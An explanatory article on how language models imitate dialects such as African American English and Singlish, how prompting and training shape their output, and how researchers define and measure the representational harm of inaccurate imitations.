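# How Inaccurate Imitations of a Dialect by Language Models Can Harm Its Speakers

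## What a dialect is and how a language model comes to write in one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in dialects of English as well as in textbook English, but speakers of those dialects sometimes dislike the results. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text messages by Singaporeans and instructed the models to reply in the sender's dialect. One reply included "damn jialat" (roughly, "really awful") and "Wah sian sia" (a groan of weariness). "Jialat" and "sian" are ordinary words in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, but a Singaporean who rated the replies found "the super exaggerated Singlish" in one of them "slightly cringeworthy". Whether such a reply harms the people whose speech it copies depends partly on what a dialect means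 to its speakers and partly on how the model came to write it.

### Dialects follow rules

A dialect, or language variety, is a form of a language that people in a region or social group share. It has its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, though outsiders tend to wrongly hear it as the standard language with mistakes in it. The quickest way to see that regularity is to look at what the dialect's speakers will not say.

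Much of the research on dialect and language models concerns African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English, African American Language or Ebonics. Many but not all African Americans use it, as do some people who are not African American, which is roughly how *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) defines it. AAE varies from place to place, but according to the *Survey chapter* on the dialect in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, its varieties have enough in common for linguists to speak of a general AAE.

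In African American English (AAE), habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker* translates "She be telling people she eight" as "She is always telling people she is eight". A speaker who means that the girl is saying so right now leaves out the "be", so "she be telling them right now" is ungrammatical in AAE. Standard English has no verb form reserved for habits. It uses the simple present for both habits ("she tells people she is eight") and lasting states ("she knows the answer"). Irish English marks habits with "do be", as in "I do be living in Cork", which an Irish letter-writer wrote in the collection that Fleisig and colleagues used.

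The AAE sentence also has no "is" before "eight". The linking verb "is" or "are" is called the copula, and leaving it out is called the zero copula. "She tall" is grammatical in AAE, but "I don't know how tall she" is not, because speakers cannot drop the copula at the end of a clause. In a doctoral thesis on the zero copula, Bender distinguishes constraints that forbid omission from those that only make it more or less likely. The second kind matters when judging an imitation, because real speakers drop the copula only some of the time. A text that drops it wherever the rules allow will look odd even if each sentence is grammatical.

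A third AAE pattern is multiple negation. "I don't never have no problems" means that the speaker never has problems, because the negatives agree and do not cancel out. Multiple negation works in much the same way in Spanish and Russian, where it is the form that schools teach.

Singlish has rules of its own. A question word can stay where the answer would go, so that "What are you buying?" becomes "You buy what?" The verb "got" can mark a statement as fact, as in "I got go Japan", meaning "I have been to Japan before". Small words at the end of a sentence, the best known being "lah", convey the speaker's attitude to what they have just said. These words are optional but not interchangeable, and a writer can easily misuse them.

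### Words, spelling and grammar on the page

A dialect in writing has no sound, so it shows only in vocabulary, spelling and grammar. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives the same complaint about a late parcel in several Englishes. The Northern British version, "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier", differs from standard English in all three ways. "Summat" is a different word for "something", "wi'" is "with" spelled to suggest a northern pronunciation, and "were" after a singular subject is a difference in grammar. Any one such mark of vocabulary, spelling or grammar is a dialect feature.

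Some spelling differences are national conventions, such as British "favour" and American "favor", and don't reflect differences in pronunciation. The rest arise because most dialects have no official spelling, so people who write in them decide for themselves how much of the accent to show in their spelling, and they often show very little.

Outsiders also notice some layers more easily than others. Vocabulary stands out, while they can overlook a missing article or an unusual word order. Model output shows a similar pattern. Fleisig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer messages written in eight less prestigious varieties of English, without asking it to imitate them. The replies kept few dialect features, and most of those were words. Often the model was repeating a word from the message. For example, when a Kenyan letter mentioned a dish of grilled meat, the reply named the dish again.

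### Rank and belonging

The standard variety of a language is the one that schools, publishers and institutions treat as correct. In the United States this is Standard American English. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) attribute a standard's status to the people it is associated with, who in the American case are middle-class white men. The status does not come from the grammar, and the same feature can rank high in one place and low in another. For example, leaving the "r" out of "car" sounds educated in London and working-class in New York. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues add that no real community speaks the standard in its pure form. It is an idealisation, and everyone's speech departs from it somewhere.

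Defenders of a common standard argue that it lets strangers understand one another and makes schools and public offices easier to run. Smith and colleagues do not deny these benefits, but they object that the standard has helped some people much more than others and has often brought stigma to the rest. One effect of this stigma is that landlords in the United States have turned away callers for "sounding Black".

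Many speakers deal with this by code-switching, or moving between varieties to suit the situation. Someone may use Standard American English at work and AAE at home. Sandoval and colleagues point out that discrimination in schools and workplaces has given Black Americans good reason to keep AAE for personal settings, and Smith and colleagues cite research on the psychological toll of constantly adjusting. AAE speakers therefore usually speak another variety too. It would be wrong to assume that every African American wants a model to answer in AAE, or that none do.

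People also switch into a dialect among others who share it, to signal that they belong to the same group. The signal works because outsiders usually can't speak the dialect fluently. For some Black Americans, AAE is part of their cultural identity. A chatbot has no hometown or family, so it is not obvious what group membership it could be signalling. One AAE speaker in the study by Fleisig and colleagues said that AAE speakers are familiar with code-switching, but "a chatbot can't make those tweaks", which left the replies "just a little...off".

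### Why the standard is the default

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. At each step it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could follow, picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the text. Developers train the model to make these predictions by running it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusting it when its predictions are off. They don't have to supply a grammar of AAE or Singlish at this stage. The model learns what it can of either dialect from patterns in whatever dialect writing the training text happens to include.

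Training text contains little dialect writing and leans heavily toward Standard American English, so in most contexts the most likely next word is a standard one. *DialectLLM* (2026), a project on generating dialogue in nine Englishes, cites this imbalance to explain why even strong models struggle to write natural dialect.

A second round of training then turns the raw model into a chatbot. Developers train it first on sample answers and then on pairs of answers, adjusting it to make the better answer in each pair more probable. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed families of openly available models through these steps. They wrote 287 requests, put each into Standard American English and several other varieties, and compared the replies. Their convergence ratio divides the extra dialect in the replies, not counting phrases copied from the request,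 by the extra dialect in the requests. A ratio of 1 means that replies to the Standard American and dialect versions differ in dialect as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the replies do not differ in dialect.

In one of these models, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 before the second round of training to 0.058 after the training on pairs. The ratio for AAE started at only 0.022, when the raw model was continuing a user's text, and training on the sample answers alone brought it close to zero. On 2 October 2026 Kou and colleagues put 100 of the requests to five chatbots in public use, among them GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None got above 0.009 for AAE, but all five answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, at ratios from 0.116 to 0.502, without any instruction to do so.

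One weakness of these ratios is that a program produced the dialect requests by applying rules to standard text, and nobody adjusted the requests to match how people really write. However, a smaller check on tweets by AAE speakers gave much the same result for the finished models.

### Getting a model to write in dialect

A model trained to answer in the standard variety can still write in a dialect. Each prediction depends on all the text so far, so changing that text can make dialect words likely. The simplest way is to add a request for the dialect. Kou and colleagues told three models which variety the user wrote in and instructed them to reply in it. They then compared how often dialect features appeared in the replies and in real tweets and text messages by speakers.

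| Model | AAE, by default | AAE, on request | Singlish, by default | Singlish, on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.9% | 57% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.9% | 59% | 0.7% | 25% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 41% | 0.6% | 39% |

*Rate of dialect features in model replies, as a percentage of the rate in authentic text, from Kou and colleagues.*

The percentages measure the quantity of dialect features, not whether a speaker would accept the text. The AAE score counts habitual "be", multiple negation, "ain't", "y'all" and several other features, but omits the zero copula because the detection software could not reliably find it. The Singlish score is based only on particles and vocabulary, and no human checked it.

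The request can also come from a developer, through the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. The system prompt that produced the exaggerated Singlish told the model to "match the sender's dialect, formality, and tone" without naming the dialect. Vaguer wording can have much less effect. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo-2-7B only to match the user's style and register, its convergence ratio for AAE rose from 0.001 to 0.003.

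Another method is to give the model a persona. On its own, this too had little effect on OLMo-2-7B. Presenting it as an assistant from the African American community raised the AAE ratio to 0.008. In practice, people often combine a persona with a named dialect. Sandoval and colleagues, for example, used early prompts that had the model play a Black American in an interview and answer in AAE. A prompt can describe the writing or the writer, and Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*. They gave models the first 25 words of a social media post and asked for the rest, first with no further guidance, then in "the same style, tone, and diction", and finally with the added information that the writer was of lower or upper socioeconomic status. The last version gives the model a social category, which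 brings in whatever the training text associates with people in that category.

Putting examples of a dialect in the prompt can work better than just telling a model to write in it. Sandoval and colleagues first told models to continue an interview in African American English (AAE). They had trouble with all three models they tried (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral), which ignored the instruction, refused, or wrote something that did not fit the conversation. Including the models' own earlier answers in the prompt helped a little, but once one answer went wrong, the later ones did too. Adding passages from real interviews with Black Americans worked best. We would expect this, because a language model continues the text it is given, and that text was now in AAE. A complaint about "AI dialect" may therefore be as much about the prompt as about the model.

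Finally, a developer can train the model further on dialect. Painter and colleagues trained three open models on about 20 million words and word pieces from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned versions for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Readers could reliably recognise the results as dialect. For some versions, the researchers also used a reward that a program calculated largely from the dialect features it detected in each answer. Human judges did not rate text from the method that optimised most strongly for this reward as the most dialectal, and a separate linguistic analysis found fewer recognisable dialect markers in it than in text from the other methods.

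## What counts as a representational harm

A representational harm is harm done by how a system depicts a group, for example by stereotyping its members, demeaning them or leaving them out. If a chatbot's Singlish makes a Singaporean cringe, any harm comes from how the reply portrays Singaporeans, not from the loss of a job or a loan. Researchers mostly agree on this wording but disagree about what the harm consists of, so they can disagree about whether a bad imitation of a dialect is harmful at all.

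### Where the idea comes from

In a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach divided the harms of machine-learning systems into two kinds, as Suresh and Guttag explain in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019). Allocative (or allocational) harms occur when people or groups miss out on opportunities or resources, and representational harms concern how a system portrays them. Crawford also presented the distinction in a 2017 keynote at a machine-learning conference, which Gizmodo reported. She pointed out that "bias" already had a technical meaning in the field, roughly an error in an estimate, or a sample that over- or under-represents part of a population. A system can be free of bias in that sense and still treat a group badly, so the field needed separate terms for these harms.

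Under the commonly used definition, from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a representational harm arises when a system shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Any one of these is enough. The first requires a comparison, so a model that wrote every variety of English equally badly, including the standard, would not meet it, though it could still demean a group, which requires no comparison. A model can fail to recognise a group by imitating its dialect badly or by never producing it, for instance by always rewriting Singlish as standard English.

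After reading 146 papers on "bias" in language technology, Blodgett and colleagues recommended treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right", without justifying their study by the allocational harms that might follow. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one paper in six cited both a representational harm, such as a stereotype, and a more distant allocational one, such as unfair rejections by a résumé filter that might one day pick up the stereotype. Many of these papers used the possible allocational harm to justify studying the representational one, but didn't measure whether it occurred.

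Their reason is that beliefs about a dialect become beliefs about its speakers. Many Americans still regard AAE as bad English and its speakers as deficient, and this view helps to justify the country's racial hierarchy. Software that wrongly scores AAE tweets as more offensive than other tweets therefore also repeats this demeaning view of AAE speakers.

This is a good reason to care about such output, but it doesn't quite establish that the output is harmful apart from its effects. If demeaning text is bad because it helps keep a hierarchy in place, then it is bad because of what it leads to, even if the effect falls on a whole society and not on one job applicant. Rival accounts of representational harm differ on whether the harm depends on such effects.

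### Allocation, service and representation

Misunderstanding a single word can lead to an allocational harm. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, recall the case of Warren Demesme, who told the police that he wanted a "lawyer, dawg". An opinion from the Louisiana Supreme Court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and so not as a clear request for a lawyer. A court made this mistake, but a suspect could lose the same protection if transcription software made it in a police interview.

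A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, on the product page for a jacket. When they typed "is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus identified the fabric and gave the care instructions. They then typed "this here jacket machine washable?", which a program had produced by applying rules of AAE grammar to the first question. Rufus didn't answer and offered links to other jackets instead. Nobody lost a legal right, and Rufus didn't portray AAE speakers in any way.

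A representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) count a model's stereotypical or offensive African American English (AAE) as a representational harm because it can reinforce listeners' prejudices about Black speakers.

Researchers have classified differences in performance between groups as different kinds of harm. Blodgett and colleagues counted them as representational harms. Deas and colleagues count them as allocational, reasoning that a useful model is itself a resource and AAE speakers get less of it. Harvey and colleagues treat them as quality-of-service harms, a category that also has its own heading in a recent survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Two papers on "representational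 harm to AAE speakers" may therefore use the term differently.

One bad imitation can also fall into two categories. A Singaporean who asks for a message in Singlish and gets something unusable has received poor service, and the message may also caricature Singaporeans. These complaints are distinct, because if an outsider had requested the same message and been happy with it, there would be no complaint about service, but any caricature would still be objectionable.

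### Writing in a dialect and judging people who write in one

Much of the best-known research on dialect and language models is about how models judge people who write in a dialect, not how models imitate it. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave five models pairs of tweets, each made up of a tweet in AAE and a version of it in standard English. They had the models link the writers to adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. According to Harvey and colleagues, the models linked the AAE tweets to more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality.

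Harvey and colleagues also criticise the pairs. The crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions followed instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, but they often removed swear words without being told to. In more than 10% of the pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than the standard version. Models tend to respond more negatively to rude text in any dialect, so tone may account for some of the gap.

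A similar bias appears where race is not the obvious explanation. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German versions. Every model they tested associated the dialects with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions about people. The models were more biased when told outright that someone spoke a dialect than when shown text in the dialect.

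Grammar alone can also change how an image generator depicts people. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) prompted Stable Diffusion for pictures of people, then repeated the prompts with small changes toward AAE, such as dropping the "is" from "a man who is going to the store". The range of skin tones in the pictures shifted, although the missing "is" contains no information about anyone's appearance. The paper leaves open whether such a shift is harmful, expected or even desirable.

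These studies show that models have learned associations between dialects and kinds of people. They do not show that models imitate dialects badly or that the imitations do harm. However well or badly a model writes Bavarian, it may or may not choose unflattering adjectives for people who write it. It is still reasonable to suspect that the associations affect the imitations. If a prompt for AAE also triggers what the model learned to associate with AAE speakers, some of those associations may end up in the imitation.

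### Three accounts of what the harm is

*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) defines representational harm as a systematic association, within a language model, between marginalised groups and negative perceptions or stereotypes. Under this definition, the harm lies in the depiction itself and doesn't require an audience, because a researcher can look for such associations without showing the model's output to anyone.

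A depiction can be bad without containing a false statement. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border. When asked directly, models often confirmed that a community had ties across the border, but they then told its story as if it were a group within a single country. This flattening appeared in 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers in Chinese and in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's answers in English. The study isn't about dialect, but an imitation of a dialect can have a similar problem when each sentence is one a speaker could say and the overall picture is still too simple.

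Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that an unfavourable association is not always wrong. For example, a model might describe people with little education as less creditworthy. That may accurately describe the economy, and removing the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need. Chien and Danks also criticize earlier definitions for not making clear whether a biased output causes inequality or only reflects it.

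Under one proposed definition, a representational harm occurs when a system's output changes someone's beliefs, attention, feelings or emotions in a way that could hurt an individual. Conduct, such as avoiding a group or attacking its members, is evidence of such a change, but it isn't the harm itself. For example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. The list is accurate, but a girl who reads it may come to think that the sport has little room for her. She has suffered a representational harm if she does, but not if the list leaves her unmoved.

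On this account, psychologists can study the harm, and Chien and Danks point to existing questionnaires for stress, social anxiety and a sense of belonging. The account also covers some harms that may be morally justified. Suppose a model replaces its all-male images of computer scientists with more varied ones, and some men become less likely to imagine themselves in the job. Chien and Danks count this as a harm to those men, which some readers will find odd, but one that may be justified because the men had no fair claim to the advantage. Calling something a representational harm in their sense therefore doesn't imply that anyone should prevent it.

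The remaining account comes from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin argued that people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but the speaker is making a request, and if the request succeeds, someone passes the salt. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, similarly separate the words of a language model's output, the act it performs, and its effects in the world. In their account, a representational harm occurs when an output has the effect of further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, a ranking that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

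Three kinds of act can do this:

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else, and presents some trait as the mark of a genuine member.
- Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart, without treating the trait as a mark of membership.
- Erasure ignores or denies differences that matter socially.

An output entrenches a hierarchy only if it presents the hierarchy as right, gives a reason for it, encourages people to act on it, or misdescribes who belongs to it. Merely mentioning a group can call a hierarchy to mind without strengthening it. Corvi and colleagues give the example of a question about where the local gay community likes to meet.

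Austin's theory usually relies on what the speaker intends. Corvi and colleagues don't want to attribute intentions to software, so they base an output's meaning on how a human hearer understands it. A gay man can use a reclaimed slur to make fun of himself, but hearers can't understand the same joke from a language model as self-mockery, because the model belongs to no group. The same seems to apply to a chatbot that overdoes its Singlish, which hearers can't take as self-mockery the way they could if a Singaporean exaggerated it among friends.

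### One bad rewrite, judged three ways

Deas and colleagues provide a test case. They started with a real AAE text, "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone & dats thee ONLY shit WRK". An annotator who spoke AAE rewrote it in standard English, ending with "that's the only thing working". They then had ChatGPT turn the standard version back into AAE. Its version began "Since Red ain't around, my head ain't right" and later included "that's the only thing keepin' me going".

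An AAE speaker could well say each of these phrases, but the rewrite is poor. The original leaves out "is" twice and has no "ain't", while ChatGPT's version uses "ain't" twice and never leaves out "is". GPT-4 did leave it out in "Since Red gone". ChatGPT's version also changes the meaning, since the speaker now seems to draw strength from a head that "ain't right".

If the harm lies in the depiction, this rewrite arguably harms AAE speakers, because the model took a thought that was fairly clear in standard English and made it confused in AAE. But Hosseini and colleagues require a systematic association, so the model would have to do this across many rewrites, and more often for AAE than for standard English.

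According to Chien and Danks, whether an inaccurate imitation of a dialect is a representational harm depends on who read it and how it affected them, so we can't tell from the text alone.

The answer is least certain under the speech-act account. Corvi and colleagues list dozens of patterns, and none of them is the imitation of a dialect. The nearest is caricaturing an individual as a member of a group. They decline to call the sentence "Sally is terrible at math" a stereotype of women, since nothing in it connects Sally's mathematics with her being a woman. The speaker in the rewrite is likewise one person having a bad time, but the request connects that person to a group by naming the dialect. In response, the model in effect offered "ain't" and "keepin'" as what makes a sentence AAE, which comes close to presenting a trait as the mark of a genuine member of the group. The case for stereotyping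 would be weaker if a chatbot had used the same wording unasked.

Now suppose that the person who asked for the rewrite is the only one who ever sees it, or that nobody does.

| Who reads it | Harm as depiction | Harm as change in people | Harm as speech act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AAE speaker who notices the errors and shrugs | Yes, if the pattern recurs | No | Yes, if the rewrite stereotypes |
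| An AAE speaker who feels mocked | Yes, if the pattern recurs | Yes | Yes, if the rewrite stereotypes |
| An outsider who takes it for real AAE | Yes, if the pattern recurs | Yes, if the false belief could hurt speakers | Yes, if the rewrite stereotypes |
| Nobody | Yes, if the pattern recurs | No | Unclear |

*Verdicts on the ChatGPT rewrite under the three accounts.*

Privacy alone doesn't make the rewrite harmless on any of the accounts. For Chien and Danks, the harm depends on who typed the request. An outsider is perhaps the most worrying reader, since an AAE speaker can correct the mistake but an outsider doesn't know it's there. Giving one person a slightly wrong idea of how AAE works is a very small harm. But Chien and Danks point out that effects too small to matter for an individual can add up across a group, and many people may be making such requests on their own.

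A rewrite that no one reads poses a problem for Corvi and colleagues. They write that a hierarchy becomes further entrenched when the model generates the output, which suggests that the harm is complete before anyone reads it. But they also hold that the meaning of an output depends on a human hearer. Without a hearer, it is hard to see what act the rewrite performs or how it could entrench anything.

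Some people will still feel that something is wrong when a model produces demeaning imitations of a dialect, even if nobody reads them. The distinction that Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark draw between harms and wrongs in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024) may explain this feeling. A person can be wronged without being harmed, as when someone spreads a lie about a neighbour and nobody believes it. We could likewise say that a developer who lets a model produce such text wrongs AAE speakers even if no one is worse off. But that would mean accepting that the unread text does no harm.

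### The argument in four steps

The case that inaccurate imitation harms the speakers of a dialect rests on four claims:

1. The dialect that models write departs from the community's own use in regular ways.
2. Readers take it as how the group talks.
3. What it conveys about the group is false, demeaning or flattening.
4. Such a depiction is a harm, or causes one.

One objection to the first claim is that models don't write a dialect in one consistent way. The Singaporean rater found GPT's Singlish exaggerated, yet when Kou and colleagues asked three open models for Singlish, the replies contained fewer than half as many dialect features as real messages. If the errors exaggerate the dialect in some cases and understate it in others, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure, they may be noise rather than a regular distortion. Communities also vary in how they speak, so it isn't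 obvious what a model's dialect should be compared with.

One objection to the claim that readers are misled is that they usually know a machine is writing. They may discount its AAE as they would an actor's shaky accent, and AAE speakers are the least likely to be fooled because they know how they talk. This objection doesn't affect accounts that locate the harm in the depiction itself, since those don't require anyone to be misled. Accounts that locate it in people's minds need the claim to explain how outsiders come to believe something false, but not to explain hurt feelings. A speaker can reject an imitation completely and still resent that a chatbot offered it as the speech of their community.

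One objection to the third claim is that getting a dialect wrong need not convey anything about its speakers. A tourist can put "lah" in the wrong place without conveying anything about Singaporeans, and the same may be true of a model. Linguists who study mock dialect reply that distortion can express contempt, whatever the speaker meant. Whether this applies to a model's text, which has no speaker, is open to dispute.

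If defenders of the last claim hold that the depiction is itself the harm, they have to explain what is bad about it when nobody ends up worse off. If they hold that the depiction causes the harm, they have to show the effect. Chien and Danks warn that tracing a psychological change to particular conversations could mean following people for years or even decades.

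## The ways an imitation can misrepresent a dialect

### Too few features and too many

A language model can misrepresent African American English (AAE) by using a feature such as "ain't" too often or too rarely. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found both kinds of error. They had three models play African Americans telling their life stories in an interview and, separately, write tweets in AAE. They compared the results with real tweets and with interviews from CORAAL, a public collection of recorded conversations with AAE speakers, using a program to count the sentences that contained each of seven grammatical features.

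| Feature and setting | Speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Multiple negation, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Zero copula, tweets | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

*Sentences containing the feature, per 10,000 sentences, from Dunlap and McCoy.*

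These errors don't all go in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" less than half as often as speakers did in interviews, and twice as often in tweets. Chance doesn't explain the errors, because speakers' rates stayed much the same when Dunlap and McCoy measured them again in ten random samples of 2,000 interview sentences, and the gap between 85 and 0.7 is far too large. Models therefore depart from a dialect in regular ways only in the weaker sense that each model has its own pattern of errors, which changes with the kind of text.

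When a prompt doesn't ask for dialect, models usually produce too few dialect features. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave models five turns of a CORAAL conversation and a one-line description of what the next speaker should say, without mentioning dialect. Depending on the model and its settings, between 5.0% and 7.5% of the generated turns contained at least one of five AAE features, compared with 14% of a sample of only 100 turns that people had spoken. The features were also unevenly distributed across conversations. Each model wrote 50 versions of every turn, and for many conversations none of the 50 contained a feature, while for a handful 46 or more did.

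A model that favours standard English can still exaggerate a dialect, so exaggeration isn't simply a matter of using too many of the dialect's features. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, which assigned standard English a higher probability than AAE even as the continuation of an AAE text. Three native speakers flagged 35.2% of the models' ordinary continuations as exaggerated. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity in the direction associated with AAE, the share fell to 5.1%. The three raters belonged to the research team, but they didn't know which texts came from the adjusted models. If their judgments hold up, pushing a model towards AAE can make its AAE less exaggerated.

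### Forms that no speaker uses

Some forms are wrong however rarely a model uses them. Speakers of African American English can say "she tall" but not "I tall", because they don't drop "am" after "I". *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) describes similar errors in sentences that a model had converted from standard Basque into the western dialect. In a sentence about a technician who hadn't arrived yet, the model added an ending that Basque reserves for subjects of verbs that take an object, though "arrive" doesn't take one. It also made up a few words that only looked dialectal, such as "totame" for "tomate" (tomato).

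Programs that produce dialect by rule make similar mistakes. AAE speakers can leave out the possessive "s", but a program that applies this rule everywhere will remove the "s" from "Reese's Pieces", the name of a sweet. *VALUE* (2022), which built a set of such rules for AAE, gives this as a case where the rule should not apply.

An imitation can also misrepresent a dialect through spelling alone. Sandoval and colleagues print a passage in which the Mixtral model, continuing an interview with an AAE speaker, has the speaker keep up good grades "even though ah wuz livin' in dat kinda environment". Some of these spellings reflect a real accent, since "dat" is a common AAE pronunciation of "that". But "wuz" is how most Americans pronounce "was", and "whut", which appears later in the passage, is how most pronounce "what". Linguists call such spellings eye dialect. They make a speaker look uneducated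 without recording anything unusual about the speech. In standard spelling, the phrase is "even though I was living in that kind of environment", which has no AAE grammar. A Black American rater chose the highest level of agreement with the statement that the passage sounded like someone making fun of how some Black Americans speak.

A model can also mix dialects. An Egyptian says "ayez" for "want", a Palestinian says "biddi" and a Moroccan says "bghit", so an otherwise Egyptian sentence with "biddi" in it doesn't sound like an Egyptian or a Palestinian. In *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked the errors that six models made when translating between English and seven Arabic dialects. Of the 6,113 errors, 8.8% involved the wrong dialect. Use of standard Arabic, or influence from it, was more common, at 14.8%.

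Imitations that use dated forms are harder to document. In an invented example, a model has a Yorkshire teenager say "thou" to her friends, though the form now survives mainly among older speakers. The nearest real examples are stock phrases. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that a model converting text into dialect added "Blimey mate" for British English and "Wah gwaan" (roughly "what's going on?") for Jamaican. "Blimey" is somewhat old-fashioned, but Jamaicans do say "Wah gwaan", and the paper, whose authors speak these dialects, describes the output as reasonable in most cases. A stock phrase becomes a problem when the model relies on it alone to show where the speaker comes from.

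### Good grammar and a false picture

Every dialect has many registers, or styles suited to particular situations, and an imitation can get the grammar right but use the wrong register. "None of my cars ain't rented" is well-formed AAE, but it is a rap lyric, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) cautions that such lyrics may misrepresent how AAE speakers would talk to a language model. A nurse who speaks AAE doesn't write to her landlord the way a rapper boasts about cars, and a model that uses the rapper's style for both can give a false idea of how she writes.

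The content of an imitation can be wrong in the same way. In another example, Sandoval and colleagues gave Llama 3 the start of a real answer about going to see a rental house with a woman who had reacted with "oh my god". In the model's continuation, the speaker recalled growing up in "some tough neighborhoods" and added "We came from nothing", though the opening hadn't mentioned a hard childhood. The problem is this invented background rather than the grammar, which contains little AAE beyond "this ain't nothing". A rater again agreed as strongly as possible that the continuation sounded like mockery.

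Dunlap and McCoy found more of this when they read ten of each model's invented interviews. Fathers were absent, drug dealers stood on the corners, and basketball was "an escape". The interviews also described mentoring and pride in Black history, and GPT-4o-mini's were distinctly more cheerful than real ones, tending to turn hardship into an uplifting story. However, the interview prompt asked for the life story of an African American, while the tweet prompt asked only for AAE, and the tweets mostly lacked these themes. This suggests that the persona triggered them more than the dialect did. Dunlap and McCoy also read only the models' interviews in this way, so we don't know how often the real speakers talked about poverty, though some surely did.

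The last of Sandoval and colleagues' examples doesn't fit any of these categories. GPT-4o-mini continued the same answer about the rental house, and said of a school that "the teachers, they be lookin' out for the kids". This is a correct use of habitual "be", but a rater agreed as strongly as possible that the text would be offensive coming from a chatbot. The rating came without a reason. The text reads a little like a school brochure, with a line about how "they celebrate our culture", and the rater may have objected to a chatbot saying "our", or to the amount of dialect. Text can therefore offend someone without containing an identifiable mistake. The three examples are among the worst that the models produced, and on average the raters did not find the models' AAE offensive.

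### Counting features where they can occur

To say that a model uses a feature too often, a researcher needs to know how often it could have used it. Dunlap and McCoy counted features per sentence, but Llama 3's interview sentences were about a fifth longer than those of real speakers, which gave it more chances to drop a copula. A better measure is the feature rate per eligible slot, where an eligible slot is a place in which the dialect allows the feature:

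$$\text{feature rate} = \frac{\text{number of times the writer uses the feature}}{\text{number of eligible slots}}$$

An invented example shows what this rate can miss. Suppose two models and a group of AAE speakers each produce a text with 100 places where standard English would have "am", "is" or "are", 20 of which come after "I". A simple program treats all 100 as eligible.

| Writer | Dropped after "I" (20 slots) | Dropped elsewhere (80 slots) | Overall rate | Share of omissions after "I" |
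|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 0 | 30 | 30% | 0% |
| Model A | 10 | 80 | 90% | 11% |
| Model B | 12 | 18 | 30% | 40% |

*Invented figures for the zero copula.*

Model A is obviously wrong. Model B matches the speakers' rate exactly, but 12 of its 30 omissions are ones that no speaker would make. A stricter program that left out the slots after "I" would measure an omission rate of 37.5% for the speakers and 22.5% for model B. This would show that B drops the copula too rarely, but it would exclude the 12 errors, which all come after "I".

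One way to catch them is to measure the distance between two distributions, here the places where speakers and a model drop the copula. If $p_i$ is the share of the speakers' omissions that fall in place $i$, and $q_i$ is the model's share, a simple version is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have nothing in common. Model B's distance is 0.40. Model A's is only 0.11, because it drops the copula almost everywhere and most of the places happen to be allowed. The rate catches A and the distance catches B, so a researcher needs both.

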